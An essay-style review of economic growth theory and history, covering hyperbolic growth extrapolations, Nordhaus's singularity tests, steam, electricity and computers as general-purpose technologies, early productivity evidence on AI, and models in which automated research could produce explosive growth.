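Growth of 2 or 3 percent a year is very recent. In the long-run estimates that Davidson cites, growth in total world output, including the part due to population growth, first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. At those three rates, output doubles in roughly 2,300, 230 and 23 years.

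A simple formula produces this pattern:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, which makes it bigger still.

Suppose B is 1, so that growth doubles whenever output doubles, and growth starts at 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 25 years. By then growth is 4 percent, so the second takes 12.5 years, the third 6.25, and so on. The total is

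25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years

and an unlimited number of doublings fits into it. Output reaches infinity in year 50. For any positive B, the wait is 1 divided by (B × the present growth rate). A smaller B delays the date but does not remove it.

Infinite output is physically impossible, so the date only shows that the formula must stop applying before then. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same formula to two thousand years of world population in 1960 and got a date of Friday 13 November 2026. The formula fitted the historical data well but failed within a few decades of publication, and population growth has since slowed to around 1 percent a year.

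Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives a reason why growth might rise with size. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Suppose output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A L^(1−b)

where b is the exponent on land. Output per person is A / L^b, which falls as the population grows. Kremer mostly assumes that, before modern times, any rise in income led to a larger population until income per person was back at subsistence. A / L^b then stays constant, so with b at one third the population rises eightfold every time A doubles.

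In the idea production function, dA/dt = d L^m A^p, multiplying the population by eight also multiplies idea growth by eight if m is 1, before allowing for the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Roodman reports that Jones used a p of about 0.5 in a simulation of growth since 25,000 BC, which would reduce the increase to a factor of 5.7. A p of −2 fits modern American data, and at that value ideas would get harder to find just fast enough to cancel the increase and keep growth constant. The feedback between people and ideas therefore produces acceleration only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Kremer estimated a B of 1.22 from population data up to 1960, which means that growth more than doubled each time the population doubled.

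Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) treats the same history as a series of steps. Hanson fitted two million years of world output with a sum of several processes, or modes, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast mode can go unnoticed for a long time if it starts small. For example, if one mode starts at 1,000 and grows 0.1 percent a year while another starts at 1 and grows 1 percent, total growth stays close to 0.1 percent for centuries. The second mode overtakes the first after about 770 years, and growth then settles near 1 percent. Hanson's modes correspond to toolmaking, farming and industry. Each grew faster than the one before, and from this pattern he projected another with a doubling time measured in days. By comparison, an economy growing 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, doubles in 2.6 years.

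Roodman returned to the smooth formula but added random shocks, so that an event such as an epidemic could delay an invention by centuries. Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, he found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. This probability is calculated on the assumption that the formula is right, so it isn't evidence for the formula.

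Most of the observations also fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which is odd because a well-calibrated forecast would put only about a fifth of them there. Perhaps this is because the estimates for ancient times are smoother than the real history was.

The date of 2047 also implies faster growth than the world has had. Leaving aside shocks and depreciation, for output to reach infinity 28 years after 2019, growth in 2019 would have to be 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7 percent a year, so the economy was already well below the curve by 2019. Starting from that rate would move the date to about 2070.

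Roodman takes the projection as a sign of instability. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if economic activity destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. In his supporting theory, output is reinvested in population, capital, skills and technology, and none of these grows at an externally fixed rate. Steady growth almost never occurs in such a model. In two simulations whose starting stocks differ by only 0.3 percent, one economy stays poor and the other explodes in about 1800. The model does not easily become stable even if research gets harder as technology advances. If a unit of research spending yields new technology in proportion to A^f, where A is the level of technology, American data suggest an f of about −3, but with Roodman's illustrative numbers a constant level of output remains unstable until f falls to −9.

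### Why the acceleration stopped

World growth first passed 3 percent shortly after 1900. With B at 0.55, it should have reached 30 percent about 55 years later, so explosive growth is more than half a century overdue. The usual explanation for the delay is that people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

Davidson dates the change to about 1880 in the leading economies. Until then, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke once higher incomes stopped producing larger families. Capital and technology still increased each other, but they ran into diminishing returns because population no longer grew with output. The idea production function then gives the steady rate from the first section, g = m n / (1−p), where n no longer depends on output. The same function can therefore describe both ten thousand years of acceleration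 and 150 years of steady growth, depending on what determines the number of people looking for ideas.

The world as a whole followed later, which helps explain why the population formula still looked good in 1960. The global average fell from about five children per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in 2015–20.

This explanation is incomplete, however. As Roodman notes, American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same pace. Growth theorists reply that growth depends on research effort, and that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population because a rising share of people went into research. That is reasonable, but it means that the rising share of researchers happened to offset slowing population growth for a very long time. Roodman thinks economists can explain acceleration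 more simply than steady growth, and that the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from acceleration.

If the demographic account is right, the steady rate is not a safe forecast either, because population growth is slowing. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible this century, but he also considers explosive growth plausible, because AI systems that could do research might take the place of the missing people in the loop.

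### Poor data and single jumps

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so researchers infer the early part of the long record from rough estimates of population and living standards. A twofold error at one date changes average growth over the following thousand years by about 0.07 percentage points a year. That is small compared with growth today, but more than twice the 0.03 percent annual growth rate that researchers are trying to estimate. The exact shape of the early curve, and the estimate of B that depends on it, therefore deserve little confidence.

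The acceleration itself is much harder to doubt. An economy that grows just 1 percent a year becomes about 21,000 times larger in a thousand years, so growth at modern rates cannot have lasted long in the ancient world. Better data could change the estimated pattern of the acceleration, but could not show that growth has always been about 2 percent.

A more serious objection is that the curve may connect separate events. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-off jumps with different causes, there is no smooth law to extrapolate. On Roodman's graph, both revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line. But the time axis shows years remaining until 2050 on a logarithmic scale, which puts equal distances between 1250, 1650, 1850, 1950 and 2000. Long periods of rough estimates therefore get about as much space as short periods of good data.

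Hanson's approach allows for jumps in the growth rate, but there are very few past jumps to base an estimate on. Two marked accelerations in 10,000 years suggest about a 2 percent chance of another in any given century. One acceleration in the past 300 years suggests a chance nearer 30 percent. The historical record does not show which period is the right one to use.

### What an extrapolation includes

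These methods have an advantage over the task formula and other forecasts that add up the effects of technology one by one. Past growth already reflects faster invention, better machines, longer lives and changes in who could work, at least as far as GDP measures them. A forecaster who extrapolates it does not have to choose between these routes or predict which invention comes next. As with CBO's 25-year average, forecasters need to add a separate effect only if new technologies raise growth more than earlier ones did.

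The record of past growth is less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe. It contains no permanent global collapse, because civilisation has survived, so it cannot show how likely one is.

Past growth also cannot show whether a new technology will break the pattern, and extrapolations from the short record and from the long record have each failed at an important moment. In 1700, a forecaster who extended growth of around 0.3 percent a year would have expected output to take more than two centuries to double. The most recent doubling took 19 years. The rising-growth formula would have given a better forecast in 1700. In 1960, however, extrapolating with that formula led to a forecast of infinite population, and constant growth turned out to be the safer assumption.

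Davidson suggests relying mainly on the recent record, which has better data, for the near future and giving the long record more weight at longer horizons. This seems sensible, though how much weight to give each is still a matter of judgement. A forecaster can also look for evidence that a break has begun.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tried to do this for information technology. The singularity is a point at which improvements in computing and AI cause growth to rise without limit. To date it, he uses growth above 20 percent a year as the threshold.

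His tests come from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers, software and similar assets). If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, rapidly improving information capital can account for more and more of production. It also helps produce more of itself, so growth accelerates. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers and capital productivity improving 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

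Before turning to production, Nordhaus checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Such a shift would speed up average growth, though it could not cause a singularity by itself. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, he found that spending had shifted slightly away from those goods, which took about 0.1 percentage points a year off consumption growth. Information technology was an exception, as its prices fell and its share of spending rose.

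He then applied six tests to production, using American data up to about 2015.

1. **Can capital easily replace labour?** The elasticity needs to be above 1. Nordhaus found that estimates are close to 1 and too imprecise to place it on either side, so the result is ambiguous. Information capital seemed to replace other inputs more easily, but for equipment this may have ceased to be true after 2000.

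2. **Is productivity growth rising?** It is not. TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014.

3. **Is capital's share of income rising?** It is, by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 percent. At the faster pace, this would happen in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Some of the rise may come from housing or from errors in measurement.

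4. **Is capital growing ever faster relative to output?** The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960. Information capital has risen relative to output, but it was too small to change the total.

5. **Is information capital a growing share of all capital?** It is, especially software and other intellectual property, although the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. On past trends it would take more than a century to become dominant.

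6. **Could faulty statistics be hiding the acceleration?** If computers were improving much faster than official figures show, the industries that use them should show unexplained gains in productivity. Nordhaus found no broad gains of this kind.

Two tests are thus weakly positive, and both put the singularity about a century or more away. Those dates are the least reliable part of the exercise because they extend past trends at a constant pace, while the process is supposed to speed up. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive.

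The negative results carry more weight, at least for the years they cover. More recent figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics do not clearly change them. TFP grew 0.8 percent in 2025, no faster than in Nordhaus's last period. Intellectual property accounted for more than half of the growth in capital input in 2024, so the fifth test would probably still be positive.

But the tests cover only one kind of break, in which information capital replaces labour. *Failed Singularity Model*, a commentary on Nordhaus's first draft, observes that growth in his simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. A technology that sped up research could begin in a few laboratories and at first have little effect on capital's share of income or the ratio of capital to output.

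## What steam, electricity and computers did to growth

Economists study old technologies to learn how a transformative technology eventually affects growth, because a new one can spread for decades before it shows up in national statistics. They usually study steam power in Britain, electric power in American factories, and the computer. Much of what forecasters expect of AI, including that its benefits will arrive late, is based on these three cases.

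### General-purpose technologies

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) introduced the term "general-purpose technologies" for technologies that are widely used, have room for improvement, and boost research in the industries that use them. The electric motor boosted research by letting engineers design better factories, as well as cutting the cost of power. In a growth model, such a technology would raise d, the productivity of research, as well as A.

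The criteria for a general purpose technology are loose enough that many things meet them. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines and electricity alongside the factory system and chemical engineering. Other economists have added the waterwheel, lasers and flexible manufacturing. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions. They suggest that some of these technologies are branches of others.

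The list was also compiled in hindsight, because nobody can know in advance how widely a technology will spread. It therefore includes only successes and leaves out technologies that looked equally promising after ten years but then stalled. As a result, the average effect of the listed technologies is probably too high an estimate for a new candidate.

### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate what steam added to British output per worker. He included both the additional steam power available to workers and the fall in its cost, which counts as total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

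Crafts's figures for stationary steam engines between 1870 and 1910 show how the method works. Horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year and income from the engines was 2.2 percent of national income, so extra power contributed 3.9 × 0.022, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell by £3.90 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year when spread over the forty years. He made similar estimates for railways, which at first ran entirely on steam.

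| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth in the sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Water power was still cheaper for many uses, and steam caught up with it only in 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital. The early engines also burned too much coal. For the same work, engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal, his burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and those of the early twentieth century burned 2.

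Even at its peak, steam accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in British output per worker. Crafts's national figures imply that output per worker grew about 1.15 percent a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam contributed about 0.29 percentage points a year over roughly the same period.

Crafts gives no separate figure for the replacement of workers, but it was probably a small part of what he measured. Steam engines mostly added to water power, which itself kept growing until about 1870. Spinning and weaving machines did replace people, but inventors had originally developed the main ones for other sources of power. Railways, a new industry, supplied about two-thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. Steam also changed where people worked. The Corliss engine, which arrived in Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and encouraged manufacturers to build larger factories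 closer together. Crafts thinks such spillovers may have been important after 1850, but he could not measure them, and his totals leave them out.

### Electricity

Electric power also spread slowly. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on the work of the economic historian Paul David, reports that two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories.

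David's explanation for the delay in factories starts with their layout. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners who first bought electric motors often kept the shafts and belts, using each motor to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but had few other benefits. The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole shift to 1880–1930 and finds that higher output from the same capital and labour mattered more than the energy saved.

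With unit drive, machines no longer had to stand near a shaft. Owners could arrange them on a single floor in the order in which materials passed through the factory. The buildings were lighter because their walls did not have to hold up the shafts. A change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. But these changes required a new factory, and it did not pay to abandon an old one that still worked. Many owners waited until the 1920s to build, when power from central stations was cheap and investment was booming. Electricity supplied slightly more than half of factory power in 1919 and almost four-fifths in 1929.

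David and Wright report that TFP in American manufacturing grew less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches, which suggests a common cause.

Output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise fastest in the same manufacturing industries, and the capital needed per unit of output fell in all but two of seventeen industry groups. This is fairly good evidence that new factory layouts mattered more than replacing workers with machines, since replacement alone would have raised output per worker but lowered output per unit of capital. Machines did replace some workers, for instance in moving materials around the factory, but many of these machines did not depend on electric power. The manufacturing figures leave out most of electricity's effects in the home, such as cheaper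 light.

David and Wright attribute the surge to electricity combined with a change in the labour market. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year arrived in the United States. The war and then new laws stopped them, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier and kept their workers longer, which suited the new factories, where one unreliable worker could hold up the whole line.

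Britain electrified its factories at about the same time as America, but without the same changes in the labour market. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, and every branch needed less capital per unit of output. The pattern was the same as in America, but the acceleration was less than a third as large. David and Wright say the difference may be due to America's supply of high-school graduates and experienced managers.

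### Computers

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in *Computer and Dynamo* that computers might be at the stage electric motors had reached in about 1900. Computers and other office machines supplied under 2 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14 percent by 1990.

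Growth in output per hour picked up in the mid-1990s. Crafts reproduces estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American business outside farming. These estimates cover computers, software and telecommunications equipment together.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using more of the equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Higher productivity in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
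| Total from information technology | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Between the last two periods, productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points and the contribution of information technology rose by 0.92, which accounts for the entire acceleration. Information technology was already contributing half of productivity growth in the years when Solow could not see computers in the productivity statistics, and growth was slow then because the other sources of growth were weak.

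Crafts concludes that computers contributed more to growth each year than steam ever did, even before 1990. Part of the gap exists because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. He estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points. Without it, computers' contribution in 1974–90 would be about 0.5 points, still above steam's peak of 0.38.

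About two-fifths of the contribution in 1996–2001 came from an industry getting better at making its own new products. The rest came from businesses that bought the equipment. For this part, the estimates cannot separate a payroll program that replaced clerks from a stock-control system that let a shop run differently. They also include any gains from reorganisation beyond the return on the equipment in the residual for the rest of the economy. Estimating automation's share of past growth, as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have done, therefore requires a model of tasks as well as growth accounts.

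### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) generalises from the electric motor to argue that productivity is mismeasured when companies adopt a general-purpose technology. These companies also have to retrain their staff and redesign the way they work. This is investment, because it costs something now and pays off later, but most of it does not appear in national accounts. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are investing and too high when the investment pays off.

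Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It moves five of them to reorganising the business for five years, and each year the five spend on this raises the company's annual output by one unit from then on. Output falls to 95 in the first year, then rises to 96, 97, 98 and 99. In the sixth year the five return to their old jobs and output jumps to 105. Because the company still has 100 workers, measured productivity falls 5 percent in the first year and then rises 10.5 percent, from 95 to 105, by the sixth. But the company also produced 5 units' worth of reorganisation in the first year, so its total output was still 100. The final gain of 5 units is a return on 25 worker-years of labour, so counting all of it as TFP growth overstates the improvement in technology.

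Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the stock market to measure the hidden investment. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by more than $1 million, they attribute the excess to training and reorganisation that went with the computers. With this correction, they estimate that American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. This implies that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, which is a lot when the official rate is around 1 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that AI's effect at the time was small but growing.

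The method depends on share prices being right. If investors overpay for technology companies, as they may during a stock-market boom, or if a company is valuable because it has little competition, the method will record reorganisation that never happened.

The J-curve is also easy to misuse in forecasting, because one would expect weak productivity figures both early in the life of a transformative technology and from a technology that will disappoint. Distinguishing the two requires evidence that companies are making the hidden investments and that these are starting to produce returns.

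### How long technologies take to spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 139 countries and 31 technologies, including recent ones in computing and clean energy. The average adoption lag was 41 years, and developing economies used the technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

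A technology that raises the level of output adds more to annual growth if it does so quickly. One that raises output by 20 percent adds about 0.5 percentage points a year if the increase takes forty years and 1.8 points if it takes ten. Baily, Byrne and colleagues make this point about generative AI, which they expect to raise the level of productivity, though they note that integrating revolutionary technologies has historically been slow.

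But the 45-year average is a poor guide to AI. It covers every country, so it reflects late arrivals in poor countries more than delays in rich ones. It also measures when a technology reaches a country, and AI systems reached most countries through the internet almost at once. The delay in American factories was different, because electric motors were available long before owners rebuilt their factories around them.

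### The evidence on AI so far

Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge that AI has all the characteristics of a general-purpose technology and will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They also think it is already speeding up research, and cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and the use of AlphaFold to study proteins. In their national figures, mostly from before July 2026, AI's effects are much more visible in investment than in productivity.

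The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), summarises figures from a Federal Reserve paper. Plans for new American data centres came to over $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. By the end of 2027, spending connected with data centres could exceed 2 percent of GDP. About half of this spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the construction boom alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the rise in share prices. These estimates cover the effects of spending and exclude any productivity gains from using AI, of which Furman sees only small and debatable signs.

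According to the same summary of the Federal Reserve paper, more than 40 percent of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent use it every day. The Census Bureau finds that about 20 percent of firms use it, while other surveys, with different questions and samples, put the figure between 58 and 78 percent. Use in research and development is still fairly low, which matters for any forecast that relies on AI speeding up invention.

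Several economists have looked for AI's effect on productivity in industry data. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, find that a few industries account for most of the rise in productivity since late 2022, and that AI adoption explains little of it. Syverson (2026) finds that productivity picked up more in sectors with more AI, but cannot rule out chance. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compare industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and see no clear change of trend in any group. Experiments find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks, but Soto and colleagues suggest that these gains are smaller in national statistics because other steps in the work have not sped up.

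Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, asked executives where their gains from AI came from. The executives mainly credited innovation and higher demand for what their firms sell, and gave less weight to cost cutting. Their answers may be biased in their own favour, and the gains they perceived were larger than the measured ones. Still, what they describe resembles the history of the electric motor more than a simple replacement of workers with machines, and a forecast based only on labour savings would miss most of it.

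AI's small effect on national productivity so far is unsurprising, since steam and electricity also had little effect when they were as new as AI is now. But AI may not take as long as they did. The annual cost of a unit of steam power fell from £33.50 in 1760 to £4 in 1910, or about 1.4 percent a year, whereas Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. Steam took a long time to raise productivity largely because the engines were poor for so long, and that part of the delay should be much shorter for AI. Electric motors took a long time because companies had to rebuild around them, and AI could face much the same delay unless it can do some of the reorganising itself.

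### Two readings of steady growth

American income per person has grown at close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification and the computer. One reading is that even great technologies do not raise the growth rate, because it depends on something else, such as the number of researchers. On this reading, if researchers had not developed computers, they would have developed something else of similar value. The other reading is that older technologies were running out of improvements, and growth would have slowed if new ones had not arrived in time.

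Information technology contributed 1.79 percentage points of the 2.43 percent productivity growth in 1996–2001. If nothing had taken its place, growth would have been 0.64 percent. If the same engineers and money would have produced equally good results elsewhere, growth would still have been 2.43 percent. Growth accounting does not show which of these figures is right. Crafts explains that his method measures how much growth came through a technology, and that finding out how much faster growth was because of it would require a model of what people would have done otherwise.

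If great technologies keep growth from falling, a projection of 2 percent growth already assumes that another one will arrive in time. AI could then succeed without raising the growth rate, and growth would fall if it failed.

British history is evidence against the strong claim that technology never raises the growth rate. On Crafts's figures, growth in output per worker rose from about 0.4 percent a year in 1780–1831 to 1.15 percent in 1831–73, and steam accounts for roughly a third of the rise. But this was the start of modern growth, so it may be weak evidence about an economy already growing at 2 percent.

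Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not independent. Electricity replaced steam in the same factories, and its best decade coincided with the end of mass immigration. Every rich country adopted all three technologies, so no comparable economy went without them. The effects are also small compared with normal fluctuations in growth. If growth varies by 4 percentage points from year to year, its average over twenty years is uncertain by about 0.9 points, more than twice what steam contributed at its peak. A major technology could have raised trend growth by half a point for two decades, or prevented a fall of the same size, without noticeably changing the record of total output.

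## Models in which technology speeds up invention

To estimate how much a technology sped up growth, economists need a model of how people make discoveries. A new tool can speed up discovery by doing a researcher's job, such as writing the code for a simulation. This is labour automation in research, and hiring more researchers would have much the same effect. A tool can also search in ways that no number of researchers could, such as by ranking billions of molecules before anyone makes one. In the idea production function, dA/dt = d L^m A^p, where A is the stock of ideas, a tool that does researchers' work adds to research effort L, while one that improves search changes d, m or p.

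### Searching among combinations

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats his example of Thomas Edison, who thought of lighting homes with electricity by combining the light bulb with the way gas companies supplied gas. N ideas make N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 and 200 make 19,900. If a fixed fraction of pairs worked and people tried them all, growth would speed up without limit.

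But researchers have to test the pairs. If each can test 50 a year, a hundred researchers would need about a year to test the pairs from 100 ideas, four years for those from 200, and 10,000 years for those from 10,000. With that many ideas, an extra one hardly helps, because there are already far more pairs than researchers can test. Growth in Weitzman's model therefore depends in the end on how many resources go into testing.

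Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl asked what happens if algorithms can predict which combinations are worth testing. Their later work, as Bazzichi and colleagues describe it, models research as a search in several stages, in which better predictions let researchers try the most promising candidates first. If 20 of the 19,900 pairs are useful, testing 1,000 at random finds one on average. If an algorithm puts half of the useful pairs in its top 1,000, testing those finds ten.

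A laboratory with ten times the staff could match that by testing 10,000 pairs at random, so at this scale the algorithm does nothing that people could not. By contrast, a small protein is a chain of about 100 units, each of which can be any of 20 types, so there are about 10^130 possible chains. No workforce could test a noticeable fraction of them. Researchers' discoveries therefore depend almost entirely on how well they choose which chains to test, and a tool that improves the choice can lead to discoveries that extra staff would not have made.

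Bazzichi and colleagues add a commercial reason why firms might not use AI in this way. In their model, a firm chooses how distant the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances, and a successful firm has a monopoly until a rival overtakes it. AI helps most with distant combinations, but it also helps rivals, so monopolies end sooner and a risky project is worth less. Under some conditions, firms attempt more radical inventions as automation increases, but return to incremental ones past a certain point. Growth can still rise, because small advances arrive more often, but it can also fall.

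Joshua Gans, whose models they review, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his models, weak AI makes it cheaper to work in well-understood fields, and only very capable AI leads scientists to more novel research. The two results come from different assumptions about competition and what AI is good at, and neither is an empirical estimate.

The evidence is also mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. The difference in output probably overstates AI's effect, since prolific scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing fits a worry that AI draws research towards subjects with plenty of data. But after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research grew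 more on proteins whose structure had been unknown than on those with known structures. AlphaFold2 may have had the opposite effect because it supplied missing information.

### When research pays for more research

Automated research can speed itself up, because discoveries raise output, and people can invest the extra output in machines that are used to make more discoveries. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model this process, and Trammell and Korinek survey the wider family of models.

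Let machines do a share a of the tasks in producing goods and a share r of the tasks in research. Tasks multiply together, so the elasticity of substitution is 1. The number of people is constant and m is 1. Now suppose A rises by 1 percent. Once the extra output has paid for more capital, both are 1/(1−a) percent higher. The additional machines raise research effort by r/(1−a) percent. But ideas have also become harder to find, and a given research effort now produces (1−p) percent less growth. Growth therefore accelerates if

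r/(1−a) > 1−p

For the American economy, a is a third and p is −2. If machines did all research, the left side would be 1.5 and the right side 3, so growth would rise for a while but would not explode. An explosion would also require machines to do more than two-thirds of the work of producing goods. A better search tool that raised p from −2 to −1 would lower the right side to 2 and reduce that threshold to half.

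If machines do everything, the left side has no limit and growth explodes whatever the value of p. Output is then A × K, and capital grows at a rate proportional to A. If p is −2, A doubles each time the number of machines rises sixteenfold. Each sixteenfold rise therefore takes half as long as the last, which is the same pattern that leads to infinite output in extrapolations from the very long record.

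Machines would then have the role in the loop that Davidson gives to growing populations before 1880. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect explosive growth: an AI workforce can grow with output, it can grow very quickly, and automating many tasks within a few years would itself raise output sharply. They consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth, although it could still be unlikely.

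### Linked research sectors

The value of p varies widely between fields, which a single value for the whole economy does not show. When m is 1, each doubling of the total research effort ever spent on a technology doubles its quality 1/(1−p) times. This return is about a third for the American economy as a whole, between a sixth and a seventh for corn and soybeans, and about 5 for computer chips, where p is about 0.8. A return above 1 means that the technology's quality grows by a larger proportion than the total research effort. If such a technology itself does the research, as AI software could, each round of improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next.

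*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that use each other's results. Suppose that 1 percent more AI research effort makes software 0.8 percent better and chips 0.3 percent better. Better software and better chips both allow more AI researchers to run. If only one of them improved, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last (0.8 times the size for software, 0.3 times for chips), and the process would die away. When both improve, each round is 1.1 times the size of the last, and the process explodes.

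Technology that speeds up invention creates a technological loop. An economic loop works alongside it, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this condition means that a dollar spent on running AI has to bring back more than a dollar of output.

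In one of their simulations, AI does all software research and other sectors are 5 percent automated, and output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to offset the growing scarcity of human work, because a task that needs people slows the feedback loop only until a machine can do it. The six years start when software research becomes fully automated, a date the simulation takes as given.

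Whether software research alone could cause an intelligence explosion depends on its return, meaning how fast software improves relative to the growth in research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers working on AI software, and finds that software has probably improved faster than that number has grown. This implies a return above 1, in which case AI systems could become far more advanced within months without any new chips. The estimated return is lower if effort also includes the computing power used for experiments, because researchers now use far more of it than they used to.

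Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* describes the same comparison as the conventional test, and raises another difficulty, the limits on how much research can be done in parallel. A million AI researchers working for a day may not achieve what a thousand could in nearly three years, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. This would make m smaller in the idea production function. Historical data come from a workforce that grew gradually, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a sudden jump.

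*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI research needs returns above 1 to both efficiency and capability. Efficiency, meaning more AI work from the same chips, increases the number of automated researchers, much as births increase a human population. Capability lets them take over harder tasks. If only capability improves, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and growth cannot continue at a steady rate. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers grows, but they are held up by the remaining tasks, which people still have to do.

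### Weak links

Those remaining tasks are the main reason why many growth economists expect AI's effects to be slow. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is e, below 1, and let k = (1−e)/e. If each task starts at a level of 1, total output is given by

Y^(−k) = the sum over tasks of (income share × level^(−k))

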